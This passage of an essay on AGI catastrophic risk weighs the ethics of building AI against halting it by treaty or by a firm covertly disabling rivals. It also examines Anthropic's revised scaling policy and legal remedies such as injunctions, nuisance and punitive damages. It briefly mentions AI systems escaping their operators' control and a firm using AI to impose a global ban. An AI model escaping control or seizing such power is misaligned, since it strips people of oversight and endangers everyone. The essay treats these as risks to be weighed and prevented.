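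It also matters whether the rescuer was entitled to continue. In another of Foot's cases, you are driving a jeep to save five people from the tide when you find someone walking on the narrow path that is your only route, with no time to get out of your way. Most people think you may not run her over. If a police officer stopped you, he would prevent the rescue, but the five couldn't reasonably complain that he had killed them.

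A supporter of the halt will say that the company in case A is like the driver of the jeep. An opponent can reply that a driver with only a 1% chance of hitting the walker might be right to carry on, particularly with five lives at stake. They can't settle this by asking whether a halt blocks a rescue, because that depends on whether the company's risk was justified.

### Choosing the baseline

The two sides may also start from different assumptions about what would happen if everyone left things alone. If the default is a world without AGI, the builders add a danger and the treaty only delays an extra benefit. If the default is that AGI development continues on its present course, the treaty takes away years of possible cures, while the builders seem to be carrying on as normal.

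Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky showed how easily a change of baseline affects people's choices. They asked people to choose between treatments for a disease expected to kill 600. When the first option was described as saving 200 people, 72% preferred it to a one-in-three chance of saving everyone. When they described the same option as 400 people dying, only 22% chose it. Campaigners on either side could probably get a similar effect by describing AGI's cures as a gain or their delay as a loss.

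Kamm thinks there is usually a correct baseline for distinguishing doing from allowing, which is what would happen if the agent didn't intervene. In case A, everyone would be safer without the company's new model, so the company imposes a risk. In case B, AGI would arrive sooner without the treaty, so the treaty imposes a delay. Premise 4 therefore passes Kamm's test. But the company's risk falls on everyone, while the delay mainly endangers people who are likely to die before the halt ends.

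An executive might object that her company is already in the race, so by carrying on it only fails to intervene. Quinn imagines a train passenger who sees someone tied to the track ahead and could stop the train, but doesn't because he wants to reach his destination. Quinn says the passenger kills that person, since the train is serving the passenger's purposes. A company that lets a dangerous training run continue because it wants the finished model is in much the same position.

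Unruh (2020), in *Doing and Allowing Harm to Future Generations*, defends a different comparison as one part of her account of harm. It compares how well off people are with how well off they were before, instead of how well off they would otherwise have been. This seems to favour the treaty, because nobody has AGI's benefits yet. But a thief who intercepts a prize cheque in the post surely harms the winner, even though she is no poorer than she was the day before. The patients could compare themselves to the winner, though her prize was certain and already hers.

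### The paralysis argument

Mogensen and MacAskill's paralysis argument against the doctrine depends on how far the effects of ordinary actions spread. When you drive to the supermarket, you slightly delay other drivers. Some of them may conceive a child that day, and a difference of milliseconds can change which of about 200 million sperm fertilises the egg. A different child is then born, who affects other people's lives and the timing of other conceptions. Over generations, your trip causes many fatal accidents and prevents many others.

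If causing harm is harder to justify than allowing it, as the doctrine of doing and allowing holds, then the deaths an action prevents don't simply cancel the deaths it causes. Mogensen and MacAskill imagine magic dice that, when rolled, will either save a life or kill someone, with roughly equal chances, and earn you a dollar either way. Most people who accept the doctrine would refuse to roll, because they think reasons not to harm people are stronger than reasons to benefit them. But driving to the supermarket is much the same gamble, except that you get groceries instead of a dollar. If you stay at home and do as little as possible, you seem only to allow whatever happens, so the doctrine apparently implies that you should stay at home.

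One reply is that nobody is responsible for effects she couldn't foresee. This requires a way to distinguish foreseeable effects from unforeseeable ones, and a fixed probability threshold won't work. Suppose you may ignore any harm below some tiny probability, and pressing a button has slightly less than that chance of killing one person. If you then learn that it has the same chance of killing a million people, you should clearly reconsider pressing it. For the same reason, a company shouldn't dismiss extinction as improbable without considering how many people would die.

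Unruh (2023), in *The Constraint Against Doing Harm and Long-Term Consequences*, offers a more promising reply. She argues that the reason against doing harm is stronger than the reason against allowing it only when the act, judged beforehand, raises somebody's risk of harm. Your trip to the supermarket is as likely to save any particular person in the distant future as to kill her, so the stronger reason doesn't apply. It does apply in case A, because the company knowingly raises everyone's risk of death by one percentage point. Her principle therefore permits ordinary life but doesn't excuse the builders.

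But it may be too generous to the firm in case C. If the attack lowers the total risk from 10% to about 9.8%, and everyone shares that risk equally, nobody's chance of death rises. The special reason against causing a catastrophe would then seem not to apply, and the firm would need no stronger justification for its 3% risk than if it had merely allowed that risk.

Mogensen and MacAskill had already considered a reply of this kind, and they answer it with a case from Kamm. A town is thinking of buying an ambulance whose computer will run over a pedestrian whenever that would save a greater number of patients on board. The ambulance might make everyone in the town safer on average, but Mogensen and MacAskill think buying it would still be wrong. If they are right, a small improvement in everyone's prospects doesn't excuse the firm in case C. Defenders of Unruh's view have to accept that the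 town may buy the ambulance or explain how its case differs from case C.

Mogensen and MacAskill's solution is to allow actions that aim to improve the very long-term future, such as reducing the risk of extinction. This would permit people to work for the treaty but little else, so they admit that it makes morality extremely demanding. It would permit a company to build AGI only if the work really makes extinction less likely. Anthropic might claim that its work does, but the company in case A can't.

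### When the harm is only probable

Causing a harm doesn't become allowing it just because the outcome was uncertain. If a poisoner's victim had a 20% chance of surviving but dies, the poisoner has still killed him. But uncertainty does make it harder to apply the doctrine that doing harm is worse than allowing it, because someone who builds AGI may cause no harm at all. An absolute ban on killing would also bring back the problem of paralysis, since almost any action carries some risk of killing someone.

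Most defenders can avoid this by treating the ban as strong but not absolute. *Deontology, the Paralysis Argument, and altruistic longtermism* gives the example of a person who may not kill one to save three but may kill one to save billions. We can then give each death an agent causes more weight than one she fails to prevent, and multiply by the probabilities as usual. Nobody knows the right weight, but the three cases show how much depends on it.

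In case A, the company causes 80 million expected deaths. If causing a death is twice as bad as failing to prevent one, its model would have to prevent 160 million deaths that nothing else would have prevented, roughly the number of people who now die worldwide in two and a half years. (This leaves out any other benefits.)

The treaty in case B saves 480 million lives in expectation and leaves about 62 million deaths unprevented. Even if it counts as causing those deaths, the treaty is still justified unless causing a death is more than about 7.7 times as bad as failing to prevent one. If AGI would have prevented every death during the halt, that threshold falls to about 1.5. The argument about blocking a rescue therefore matters much more to people who expect AGI to cure nearly everything at once.

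The attack in case C creates three percentage points of risk and reduces the risk from the race by about 3.2 points. Anyone who thinks that causing a death is at least 10% worse than failing to prevent one should reject the attack, although it would leave everyone slightly safer.

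## Testing whether "every option is unilateral" proves too much

Step 5 of the parity argument is that some party acts on everyone without consent, whichever course the world takes. This is hard to deny, but only because so many things count as acting on everyone. A mathematician who publishes a theorem may change how the whole world encrypts its messages. A couple who have a child affect who will be born in later generations, and so does a trip to the supermarket. A government that vetoes a treaty leaves every other country without it. None of them asks for everyone's consent. If that makes an act unilateral, nearly every act is, and the word doesn't distinguish the builders of AGI from anyone else.

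A supporter of the parity argument might welcome this result, since she wanted to show that "unilateral" is no special objection to stopping the builders. But she can't then use the word as an accusation in premise 3. If calling a pivotal act unilateral doesn't count against it, calling AI companies unilateral, as Torres does, doesn't count against them either. The weak conclusion still stands, but the strong conclusion requires another reason to think the builders act wrongly.

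### Dropping the word or measuring it

We could avoid this problem by dropping the word "unilateral" and comparing the options by their other features, such as how many lives they save and whether they are legal. This is often enough. But suppose a firm could secretly use its AI to achieve exactly what the treaty in case B does, with the same five-year halt and the same fall in risk. Both plans would save the same number of lives, yet many people would prefer the treaty because nobody gave the firm the right to decide. If we drop the word, we still need some way to express that complaint.

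The other way out is to treat being unilateral as a matter of degree, like being noisy. Everybody makes some noise, but we can still complain about a neighbour's drums. To judge how unilateral an act is, we can ask five questions:

1. How much does it change the prospects of people who had no say?
2. How hard would it be to undo?
3. How hard is it for the people affected to challenge it in time?
4. How far is the actor from having to answer to them?
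5. How far does it take the choice away from everyone else?

The third and fourth questions can have different answers. A president who orders a missile strike gives nobody a chance to object beforehand but must face the voters later. A judge appointed for life never faces the voters, but the losing side can appeal. The second and fifth questions can also have different answers. A firm that used a powerful AI to enforce a worldwide ban on AI research could lift the ban whenever it liked, but nobody else could.

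The table scores five options from 0 (hardly at all) to 2 (a great deal), so a higher total means a more unilateral act. The statute is the kind of law that Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher at Anthropic writing in his own name, favours in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*. It would bar a company from going ahead with a dangerous project until a neutral third party had certified that the project met clear safety standards. The open campaign tries to persuade the public and governments to support a halt.

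| Option | Size of effect | Hard to undo | Hard to challenge | Doesn't answer to those affected | Pre-empts others' choices | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Case A: a company trains a new model | 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 8 |
| A statute in one country | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| Case B: the five-year treaty | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 6 |
| An open campaign | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Case C: a firm disables its rivals | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 10 |

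In Case A, the company adds 80 million expected deaths and risks an extinction nobody could undo. People can campaign for a law against the training, but they may not hear about it until the model is finished. The directors answer to investors, not to the farmer who has never used a computer. Unless the model causes a catastrophe, governments can still ban the next one, so the company only partly pre-empts their choice.

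Real companies might do slightly better on the fourth question. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the chief executive and one other officer normally decide whether a model is safe enough. If they rely heavily on the argument that rivals are dangerous too, they also need approval from the board and from the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps choose the directors. This limits the chief executive's power, but the people in danger don't choose the board or the Trust.

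A law that stops AGI development in one country has a smaller effect than a treaty because companies elsewhere can continue. Legislators can repeal it, but that won't bring back patients who died waiting for a cure. Its opponents can lobby, sue and vote. Legislators answer to their own citizens but not to the foreigners the law also affects.

**Case B.** The treaty gets the highest score for size even though most of its effect is good, because the first question is about how much one party decides for others, not how well. Governments can renegotiate the treaty, and the choice returns to everyone after five years. It scores worse than the statute on the third question because some of the governments that sign it are dictatorships.

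People running an open campaign answer to hardly anyone, but they can affect the public only by talking to it, so their high score on the fourth question matters very little.

In **Case C**, the firm risks an irreversible catastrophe and breaks the law. Some people who call pivotal acts unilateral mean that the acts would surprise almost everyone with any influence over the world. This attack would do so, because it would fail if the rivals had time to object. If it works, only the firm can decide whether AI development resumes.

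Adding the scores treats the five questions as equally important, which is arbitrary. But case C scores at least as high as case A on every question, case A at least as high as the treaty, and the treaty at least as high as the statute, so those four stay in the same order whatever weights we choose. Only the campaign's position relative to them could change, and it would rank above the statute only if the fourth question had more weight than the first two combined.

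The scores are easier to dispute. Someone who thinks AGI poses no danger would give case A zero for size and for being hard to undo. Its total would fall to 4, and the treaty would score as more unilateral than the training it prevents. Carlsmith's main worry about an international halt is that it could concentrate power. If only a body like a world government could enforce the treaty, the treaty would deserve a 2 on each of the last two questions, and its total would equal case A's. He adds that governments already use weaker tools, such as the Chemical Weapons Convention, international nuclear inspections and export controls. The treaty's score depends on whether tools like these would be enough to enforce it.

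The test also has to handle the examples that raised the problem. Nobody can unpublish a theorem, but most theorems score close to zero on size and pre-emption, because other people decide what to do with them. (A theorem that let anyone build AGI on a laptop would score much higher.) A child's birth is irreversible too, but it is as likely to help any particular stranger in the distant future as to harm her. The parity argument is right, however, about the treaty in case B and a veto of it. The veto would leave everyone with the 10% risk and deny other countries the agreement they wanted, so it could score about as high as the treaty itself.

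An act with a high score isn't necessarily wrong. In 1983 Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer, judged on his own that a warning of American missiles was a false alarm, and few people object that he didn't consult them. But an act with a high score needs a better justification, and the parity argument gives the firm in case C little help with that. The firm can say that the builders also act unilaterally, but its attack is more unilateral than what it wants to stop.

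### The builders' version of the argument

An AGI developer can also use this argument to claim that, if its rivals are already endangering everyone without consent, there is no special objection to joining them. Anthropic's reasoning is more careful, but it also starts from what rivals are doing.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) described the company's commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. An Anthropic researcher had earlier defended such policies in the post *RSPs are pauses done right*. In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the policy and dropped the pledge to pause, as Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reported.

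Anthropic explained that if one company paused while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful company would lose its ability to do safety research. It conceded that this hadn't yet happened. In a separate announcement, Anthropic (2026) gave three more specific reasons: its tests could no longer show that its models were safe but couldn't prove them dangerous either, the political climate had turned against regulation, and no company could meet the strictest requirements alone. According to PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, said it made little sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

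The new policy still promises to delay in some cases. If Anthropic has a clear lead with a highly capable model, it will delay until it can make a strong case that the model is safe or until it loses the lead. If all its close competitors can show that they have contained the risk of catastrophe, it will delay until it matches them. The July 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* adds that the company "would strongly consider pausing" in other situations. These promises don't cover a close race against careless rivals, which is the situation people fear most.

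Anthropic may justify going ahead in such a race with a "marginal risk analysis", which it defines as arguing that its own systems are relatively less risky in view of "the risks unavoidably posed by other AI systems". If it does, it has to publish what it knows about its competitors and explain what it has done to encourage regulation. This requirement is useful, but "unavoidably" is doubtful, since OpenAI could say the same about the risk from Anthropic.

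The builders also use "unilateral" in a different sense from their critics. Anthropic writes of its own safety recommendations for the industry that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally". More than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a petition in 2026 acknowledging that competition prevents any one company from slowing down unilaterally, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. They mean that a company would be stopping alone, whereas the critics mean that a company acts on people who haven't agreed. Stopping alone is barely unilateral in the critics' sense, because the company would only be withholding help that it was free to withhold. It may be futile or bad for business, but it doesn't wrong the public in the way that the critics say building does.

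### Two defences from inside Anthropic

Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewriting of the policy, defends it in a personal capacity in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026). He argues that if Anthropic paused alone today, it would look "deluded and over-alarmist" and encourage its competitors. He thinks some companies close behind the leaders would see a pause as an opportunity. He allows that pausing alone could be right in future, and for reasons other than its consequences, but he doesn't want to promise it in advance. He also accepts that "We can't leave this up to the companies."

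In 2023 Karnofsky helped METR, an organisation that tests AI models, to develop policies of this kind. METR suggested an escape clause for a company whose rivals were racing ahead. The company could continue only if it had exhausted other ways to prevent the danger, including intensive lobbying for regulation, and had told its staff, its board and the authorities that its own work was no longer safe. Karnofsky now thinks this wording was too dramatic, because companies are likely to spend a long time unable to prove either safety or danger. He may be right that the evidence will remain inconclusive, but the clause at least required a company to disclose when it was using its rivals to justify unsafe work.

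Some readers of Karnofsky's post accuse Anthropic of breaking a promise. One recalls employees saying more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company, and another says people chose careers because of it. Karnofsky replies that he has seen few specific examples and that Anthropic always reserved the right to revise the policy. This is a fair point, but it also means that the old pledge gave outsiders very little control. If a company can cancel a promise when it becomes hard to keep, the people who relied on it can hardly hold the company to account.

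Carlsmith's defence is more striking because he concedes so much. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, he explains why he took a job helping to design the character of Anthropic's AI model, Claude. He thinks the technology has a double-digit percentage chance of destroying humanity's future, and that "no private company should be in a position to impose this kind of risk". He denies that medical and economic benefits currently justify the risk. He says the only viable justification for trying to build superintelligence is that someone else may build it anyway, and that even this can be a bad excuse, for example when the real motive is "I want to be part of the action."

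He still thinks Anthropic probably does more good than harm. It can share safety research, show others how dangerous its models are and support regulation, and he feels worse when he imagines the industry without it. But he notes that this comparison is weakened because Anthropic's staff would be doing something else if the company didn't exist, and some of them might be making other companies safer. He also argues that someone can rightly work on safety at a company that does harm overall, since one employee's work may push in a better direction than the company's. His job could therefore be justified even if Anthropic isn't.

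One reader replied that the post reads like a case against taking the job, and that Carlsmith ignored the option of campaigning for a treaty to restrain all the companies. This is a good objection to anyone who thinks the only choices are joining the race and doing nothing. But Carlsmith supports such restraint and thinks people inside the companies can help bring it about.

His argument also depends on what rivals would do if Anthropic stopped. In his later essay he imagines two countries racing to build superintelligence. You put the chance of extinction at 50% if your country builds it first, 60% if the other does, and 10% if neither rushes. If the other country is going to rush, rushing too lowers the risk by ten percentage points. If it is willing to wait, rushing raises the risk by 40 points. Game theorists call this a stag hunt. Unlike in a prisoner's dilemma, each side does best by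 cooperating if the other does too. But if each assumes the other will rush, both will rush, and each will think its assumption was right.

Carlsmith thinks at least some competitors would keep going whatever anyone else did. If so, Anthropic has a reason not to stop alone, but it still has every reason to seek an agreement and keep to it. According to Axios, in June 2026 Anthropic became the first leading AI company to call explicitly for a coordinated global way to pause. Carlsmith also says a company might drop out regardless of what its rivals do, because it decides that being the one to destroy humanity is unacceptable even if someone else is going to do it.

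### Accepting the argument from one side only

Someone can use the parity argument against the builders and still reject it when a builder uses it, provided she uses it to defend a statute or the treaty. Both score lower than case A, and both make people safer without building anything dangerous. The company in case A adds to everyone's risk. Even if its rivals' behaviour shows that being unilateral is no special objection to its project, people can still object that the project endangers them.

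It is much harder to accept the argument in case C but reject it for a builder like the one Anthropic claims to be. Suppose a careful company's model adds three percentage points of risk, but its safety research reduces the risk from its rivals by 3.2 points. The firm in case C adds and removes almost the same amounts. Unlike that firm, the careful company acts lawfully and doesn't attack its rivals' computers. Anyone who would permit the attack because it slightly lowers total risk should therefore let the careful company build too. The alternative is to hold that so small an improvement doesn't justify endangering strangers, which rules out both.

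### Whose complaint disappears

These verdicts would follow from the principle that a party's wrongdoing weakens its own complaint against similar treatment but leaves third parties' complaints intact. Suppose two factories pour poison into a river, each enough to kill everyone in the village downstream. Neither owner has much of a complaint about the other's waste, but the villagers can complain about both factories. If each owner could excuse himself by saying that the other would have killed the villagers anyway, the villagers would have no complaint against anyone. So a company can't answer the farmer by saying that its rivals would have put him in the same danger.

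Suppose instead that the first factory's waste is acidic and the second's is alkaline, so that the second makes the water safer to drink. The villagers then have little reason to complain about the second factory, but only because it helps them, not because the first owner did wrong. Anthropic's defenders likewise need to show that the company reduces the overall danger, not just that other companies are dangerous.

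The first half of the principle has limits too. A burglar can't complain much if someone steals back what he took, but he can complain if someone burns down his house. The companies' own risk-taking therefore weakens their objection to a statute or treaty much more than their objection to violence. How far wrongdoers lose their protection against force is a separate question.

The principle also applies to people who want to stop the builders. The builders' conduct does not cancel the patients' complaint against the treaty or the farmer's complaint against the firm in case C, so supporters of either plan must give the patients or the farmer some other justification for it.

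The farmer can't check for himself Anthropic's claim to make him safer, or find out when the company would stop. Carlsmith says there may come a time when Anthropic should drop out of the race, and wishes he were more confident that it would. Karnofsky said in February 2026 that he had written down the circumstances that would call for a pause, but only in a private document. Under the July 2026 policy, Anthropic must get an outside review of a risk report if the Trust requests it, or if the report both covers a model that can dramatically speed up AI research and leaves out information a reader would need to judge the risk. Anthropic chooses the reviewers, with the Trust's approval.

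## What courts can do about a catastrophic risk before harm occurs

A judge can order a company to hand over its private risk estimates, make its staff testify under oath and, if the law allows, order the company to stop. But courts usually get involved after somebody has been hurt, and tort law, which lets injured people sue, mostly awards them money. After extinction, nobody would be left to sue, pay damages or hear the case.

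The usual rules on damages also fit extinction poorly. Johnson (2009), in *The Black Hole Case*, points out that American tort law generally awards nothing for death itself. Relatives can claim for their own loss, and the estate can claim for what the victim suffered before she died. Someone who instantly kills a person with no family may therefore owe nothing. Damages for a disaster that instantly killed everyone might also be zero, because no relatives would survive to claim.

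### Injunctions against a danger

An injunction is a court order to do or stop doing something. To get a permanent injunction in an American federal court, a plaintiff (the person suing) normally has to show that she faces an irreparable injury, that money would be an inadequate remedy, that she would suffer more without the order than the defendant would with it, and that the order wouldn't harm the public interest. She also needs a recognised legal claim, such as nuisance. Extinction would be an irreparable injury, but it is hard for a plaintiff to prove that she faces it.

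Johnson gives two reasons why courts rarely ban conduct just for being unreasonably dangerous. Judges are better at settling points of law than at predicting events, and once they ban an activity, nobody finds out whether it would have hurt anyone. Regulators and the police also tend to act before courts do. For example, if a drunk neighbour fires a gun in his front yard while your children are outside, you call the police.

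Courts do sometimes forbid a dangerous activity before it causes harm. In *Harris Stanley Coal* (1946), a railway company in Kentucky wanted to stop a mine from removing its underground pillars, which might have sent part of a mountain onto the tracks. The trial judge refused, partly because a landslide would kill people only if a train was passing at the time. The appeals court overruled him, writing, "A court of equity will not gamble with human life, at whatever odds".

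Taken literally, that sentence would bring back the problem of paralysis, since running a railway also gambles with human life. The decision is better read to mean that a court can act to prevent a disaster even if it isn't probable. More recent law is less helpful to plaintiffs. In *Winter v. NRDC* (2008), the Supreme Court held that anyone seeking a preliminary injunction, which lasts until the trial is over, must show that irreparable harm is likely, not just possible. An extra 1% chance of extinction isn't "likely" in the ordinary sense, so the plaintiff in case A would have to persuade the judge that exposure to the risk is itself a harm, as Oberdiek argues.

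### Suing to stop the Large Hadron Collider

In March 2008 Luis Sancho and Walter Wagner, who lived in Hawaii, sued to stop the Large Hadron Collider, a 27-kilometre ring under the French-Swiss border where physicists collide particles. The U.S. District Court for the District of Hawaii's *Sancho v. U.S. Department of Energy et al* (2008) describes three ways they thought it might destroy the Earth: by creating a tiny black hole that swallowed the planet, by setting off a reaction that turned everything into a single "strangelet" (an exotic lump of matter), or by producing a magnetic monopole that started another runaway reaction.

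The collider belongs to CERN, a European laboratory, but American agencies had helped to pay for it. Sancho and Wagner therefore relied on the National Environmental Policy Act, which requires federal agencies to write an environmental report before any "major Federal action" that would significantly affect the environment. Judge Helen Gillmor dismissed the case that September without deciding whether the collider was safe. The United States had contributed $531 million, less than 10% of the construction cost, and had no vote on CERN's council. She concluded that American involvement didn't amount to a major federal action, so she had no jurisdiction. She accepted that the debate was "of concern to more than just the physicists", but thought it belonged in politics. Even if Sancho and Wagner had won, the result would only have been a pause while officials wrote a report, as Johnson notes.

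On appeal, the Ninth Circuit's *Luis Sancho, et al v. US Department of Energy, et al* (2010) upheld the dismissal for a different reason. It found that Wagner lacked standing, which requires a plaintiff in federal court to show an actual or threatened injury, a causal link between that injury and the defendant's conduct, and a likelihood that a favourable ruling would help. Wagner failed on all three. The judges held that "Speculative fear of future harm" wasn't an injury. The American government didn't control the collider, and CERN had never been properly served, so no ruling could have stopped the collider.

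European plaintiffs also failed. Johnson reports that a Swiss court dismissed a suit because a treaty gives CERN immunity, and that the European Court of Human Rights sent a short email, without reasons, refusing to order a temporary halt. In Germany, a plaintiff wanted the courts to make her government use its CERN membership to prevent the collider from running at full power. The Federal Constitutional Court declined to take up her complaint in February 2010. It reasoned that she had to give a coherent account of how the experiments might cause harm, even if the harm she feared was the destruction of the Earth.

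No court ruled on the physics. Someone suing an American AI company would avoid several of these obstacles, because the company has no treaty immunity and a judge could order it directly to stop training a model. She would still have to show that her fear wasn't speculative, but she could quote the company's own researchers, whereas Wagner was contradicting nearly every expert in the field. Hubinger's estimate doesn't prove that AI will kill anyone, but Anthropic would find it awkward to call the fear speculative.

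### Weighing a tiny chance of total loss

Johnson's article is mainly about what a judge should do if a case like this reached a hearing. Some courts grant a preliminary injunction when the plaintiff raises "serious questions" and the balance of hardship tips sharply in her favour. Stopping the collider would have idled thousands of people and delayed important discoveries, but losing the planet would plainly be worse. The injunction therefore depended on whether the questions were serious, and no judge could check the physics herself. Expert witnesses wouldn't have settled it either, since in Johnson's view nearly all of them feared for their careers or their lives.

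Learned Hand's formula, which compares the burden of a precaution with the expected loss, is no more helpful. If extinction is infinitely bad, a risk of one in a trillion justifies any precaution, while a risk of exactly zero justifies none. Physicists who say there is "no risk of any significance" could mean that the risk is tiny or that it is zero.

Cost-benefit calculations with finite numbers also give unstable answers. Richard Posner, an American judge and legal scholar, did one for a smaller collider on Long Island. He put its benefits at $2.1 billion and its costs at $1.7 billion, and assumed a one-in-a-million chance over ten years of an extinction valued at $500 trillion. That makes the expected loss from extinction $500 million and gives the project a net loss of $100 million. Johnson changed two of Posner's guesses, raising the annual benefit from $250 million to $350 million and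 lowering the value of a life from $50,000 to $35,000, and got a net gain of $1.1 billion. If a life is instead worth $5 million, a figure economists have derived from the extra pay workers demand for dangerous jobs, the expected loss from extinction alone is about $30 billion.

The calculation is less sensitive to its assumptions in case A, because the probability is much higher. Even at Posner's $50,000 a life, a 1% chance of killing eight billion people is an expected loss of $4 trillion. At $10 million a life, it is $800 trillion. A company might claim that its model was worth more than $4 trillion, but hardly more than $800 trillion. The two sides would probably spend most of the trial arguing about whether the probability was really 1%.

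Johnson proposes that judges who can't evaluate the science themselves should examine the scientists behind it. A judge can ask whether the theory behind a safety claim is new or changing quickly, whether the work might contain mistakes, whether the group discourages dissent, and whether the people vouching for safety have a stake in the project. CERN did poorly on these questions. In 1999 physicists said that no accelerator in the foreseeable future could make a black hole, but within two years theorists had shown that CERN's Large Hadron Collider might. In 2003 the safety argument was that any black holes would evaporate, but a respected theorist later questioned that too. By 2008 CERN was relying on an argument from observations of white dwarf stars, made in papers by scientists who all had ties to CERN. Johnson also reports that four physicists had regarded a one-in-5,000 risk of destroying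 the Earth as "comfortable".

Part of the method comes from the philosophers Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg, who point out that an expert's estimate holds only if the argument behind it is sound. Suppose experts report a risk of one in a billion, but one in 1,000 such reports contains a serious error, and in those cases the risk is one in 1,000. The overall risk is then about one in a million, a thousand times the reported estimate.

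This approach could stop many harmless projects, because almost every large project has proud insiders and experts with a stake in it. A judge who finds defects in a safety argument has a reason to distrust it, but she still doesn't know how likely the disaster is. Johnson thought the odds of a black-hole disaster were slim and took no position on whether to stop the collider. His method might work better against an AI company, because the company already admits the risk exists. The judge could concentrate on how the company behaved, such as whether managers cut tests short or ignored staff who raised concerns.

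### Public nuisance

A public nuisance is an unreasonable interference with a right the public shares, such as health or safety. The Restatement (Second) of Torts, an influential summary of American law, says that conduct may be unreasonable if it significantly interferes with public health or safety, if a law forbids it, or if its effects are long-lasting and the person responsible has reason to know they are significant. No law forbids the training in case A, so the plaintiff would have to rely on the danger to public safety.

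A nuisance claim can succeed before anyone is hurt. In *Village of Wilsonville v. SCA Services* (1981), the Supreme Court of Illinois upheld an order closing a hazardous-waste dump that might have exploded or leaked, even though the dump had permits. The court said it didn't have to wait for the disaster, but it also found that harm was highly probable. One judge, Howard Ryan, agreed with the result but proposed that the more severe a possible harm is, the less probable it has to be for a court to act. A 1% chance of extinction could easily be enough under his rule, though it would probably fail under the majority's.

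The rules on who may sue are a bigger problem. A public official such as a state's attorney general can sue on everyone's behalf, but a private person traditionally needs an injury different in kind from everyone else's. Extinction would affect everyone in the same way, so the farmer might be unable to sue. The Restatement would relax this rule for people who represent the public and want an order instead of money. A neighbour of a data centre could sue over its noise, but a judge could resolve that complaint by ordering better soundproofing, which would not reduce the risk of extinction.

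### Strict liability

Most accident victims have to prove that somebody was careless, but strict liability removes this requirement for "abnormally dangerous" activities. Weil's *Your AI Breaks It?* gives the examples of a neighbour's pet tiger biting off your hand and rubble from nearby blasting hitting you. Fletcher would say that these risks are nonreciprocal, but American judges more often use the six factors in the Restatement.

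| Factor | Does it apply in case A? |
|---|---|
| High risk of some harm | Yes, if a 1% chance of death counts as high |
| Any harm is likely to be great | Yes |
| Reasonable care can't remove the risk | Probably, since nobody knows how to make the model safe |
| The activity isn't common | Yes, very few companies train such models |
| The place is unsuitable | Everywhere is equally unsuitable |
| The danger outweighs the value to the community | Disputed |

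Judges weigh these factors together, so a plaintiff doesn't need all six. Gabriel Weil, a law professor, thinks developing the most advanced AI should qualify. This would help people injured by a company that had taken every known precaution, since they couldn't prove negligence. But judges developed the doctrine for physical dangers such as explosives, and might hesitate to apply it to software.

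Strict liability still pays out only after an accident. It makes companies more careful beforehand if they expect to pay, but that incentive disappears for very large disasters. Weil explains in Noema that if an AI system killed a million people, the compensation would bankrupt its developer. At $10 million a life, the company would owe $10 trillion. It therefore has no financial reason to care whether the worst case is a million deaths or eight billion.

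### Charging for disasters that didn't happen

In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, Weil proposes making companies pay for the risk of the largest disasters when they cause smaller ones. Courts would use punitive damages, which they award on top of compensation, to "pull forward" the liability that a company would otherwise escape.

Suppose a company's AI system has a one-in-100-million chance of killing all 8 billion people. That is 80 expected deaths, or $800 million at $10 million a life. Suppose there is also a 10% chance that the same flaw will cause a smaller accident, in which the system breaks into a hospital's computers and does $50 million of damage. If that happens, the court awards the hospital $50 million in compensation plus $8 billion in punitive damages. Before the accident, the company can expect to pay 10% of that $8 billion,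 or $800 million, which equals the expected harm from the deaths. It therefore has a reason to buy any precaution that costs less than the expected harm it prevents.

An advantage of tort liability is that regulators don't have to know which precautions work. The company knows its own systems best and can find the cheapest way to reduce the risk. But Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung think tort law should mainly fill gaps until proper regulation is in place. Weil (2024) replies in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* that liability directly addresses the central problem.

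One objection is that companies would concentrate on preventing the accidents that trigger punitive damages. A company might stop its system from attacking hospitals without reducing the chance of extinction. People would then lose the warnings that small accidents provide. In the comments on *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, Weil accepts that this could happen. He would set the damages according to how far preventing the smaller harm also reduces the larger risk. Damages would be high if both came from an AI system escaping its operators' control, and low if a cheap filter could prevent the small accident without affecting the large one. This rule seems right, but juries would find it very hard to apply.

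The court would also need an estimate of the chance of extinction, but the dispute would be about a particular flaw that had already caused an accident, which is easier to investigate than AGI in general.

American constitutional law is another obstacle. The Supreme Court held in *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003) that punitive damages should rarely reach ten times the compensation, and the award in the hospital example is 160 times the compensation. In *Philip Morris v. Williams* (2007), the Court held that a jury may not use punitive damages to punish a defendant for harming people outside the lawsuit. The damages Weil proposes would be almost entirely for endangering such people. He acknowledges that current law greatly limits punitive damages and wants to change it, but a statute can't override the Constitution.

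The proposal also works only for fairly small risks. Suppose the company can pay at most $1 trillion and there is a 10% chance of a smaller accident. Its expected punitive damages are then at most $100 billion, which is equivalent to the expected harm from a one-in-800,000 chance of extinction. The risk in case A is 8,000 times greater. If the flaw kills everyone without first causing a smaller accident, the company pays nothing.

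### Licences, insurance and the nuclear cap

A licence works earlier than any lawsuit because the company needs permission before it starts. The applicant typically has to show a regulator that it meets safety standards, and the regulator can refuse the licence or later withdraw it. Lawmakers can also require insurance so that money is available if something goes wrong. The insurer then has a reason to inspect the company, because it may have to pay.

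The United States used both for nuclear power, but limited what the industry could owe. Nuclear companies told Congress in the 1950s that they would have to leave the business if they faced unlimited liability. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 capped total liability for one accident at $560 million and made operators buy as much private insurance as the market offered. By 1978, private insurers would have paid the first $140 million, plant owners $315 million between them, and the government the remaining $105 million. In exchange, the industry had to waive its legal defences after a serious accident, so victims wouldn't need to prove fault.

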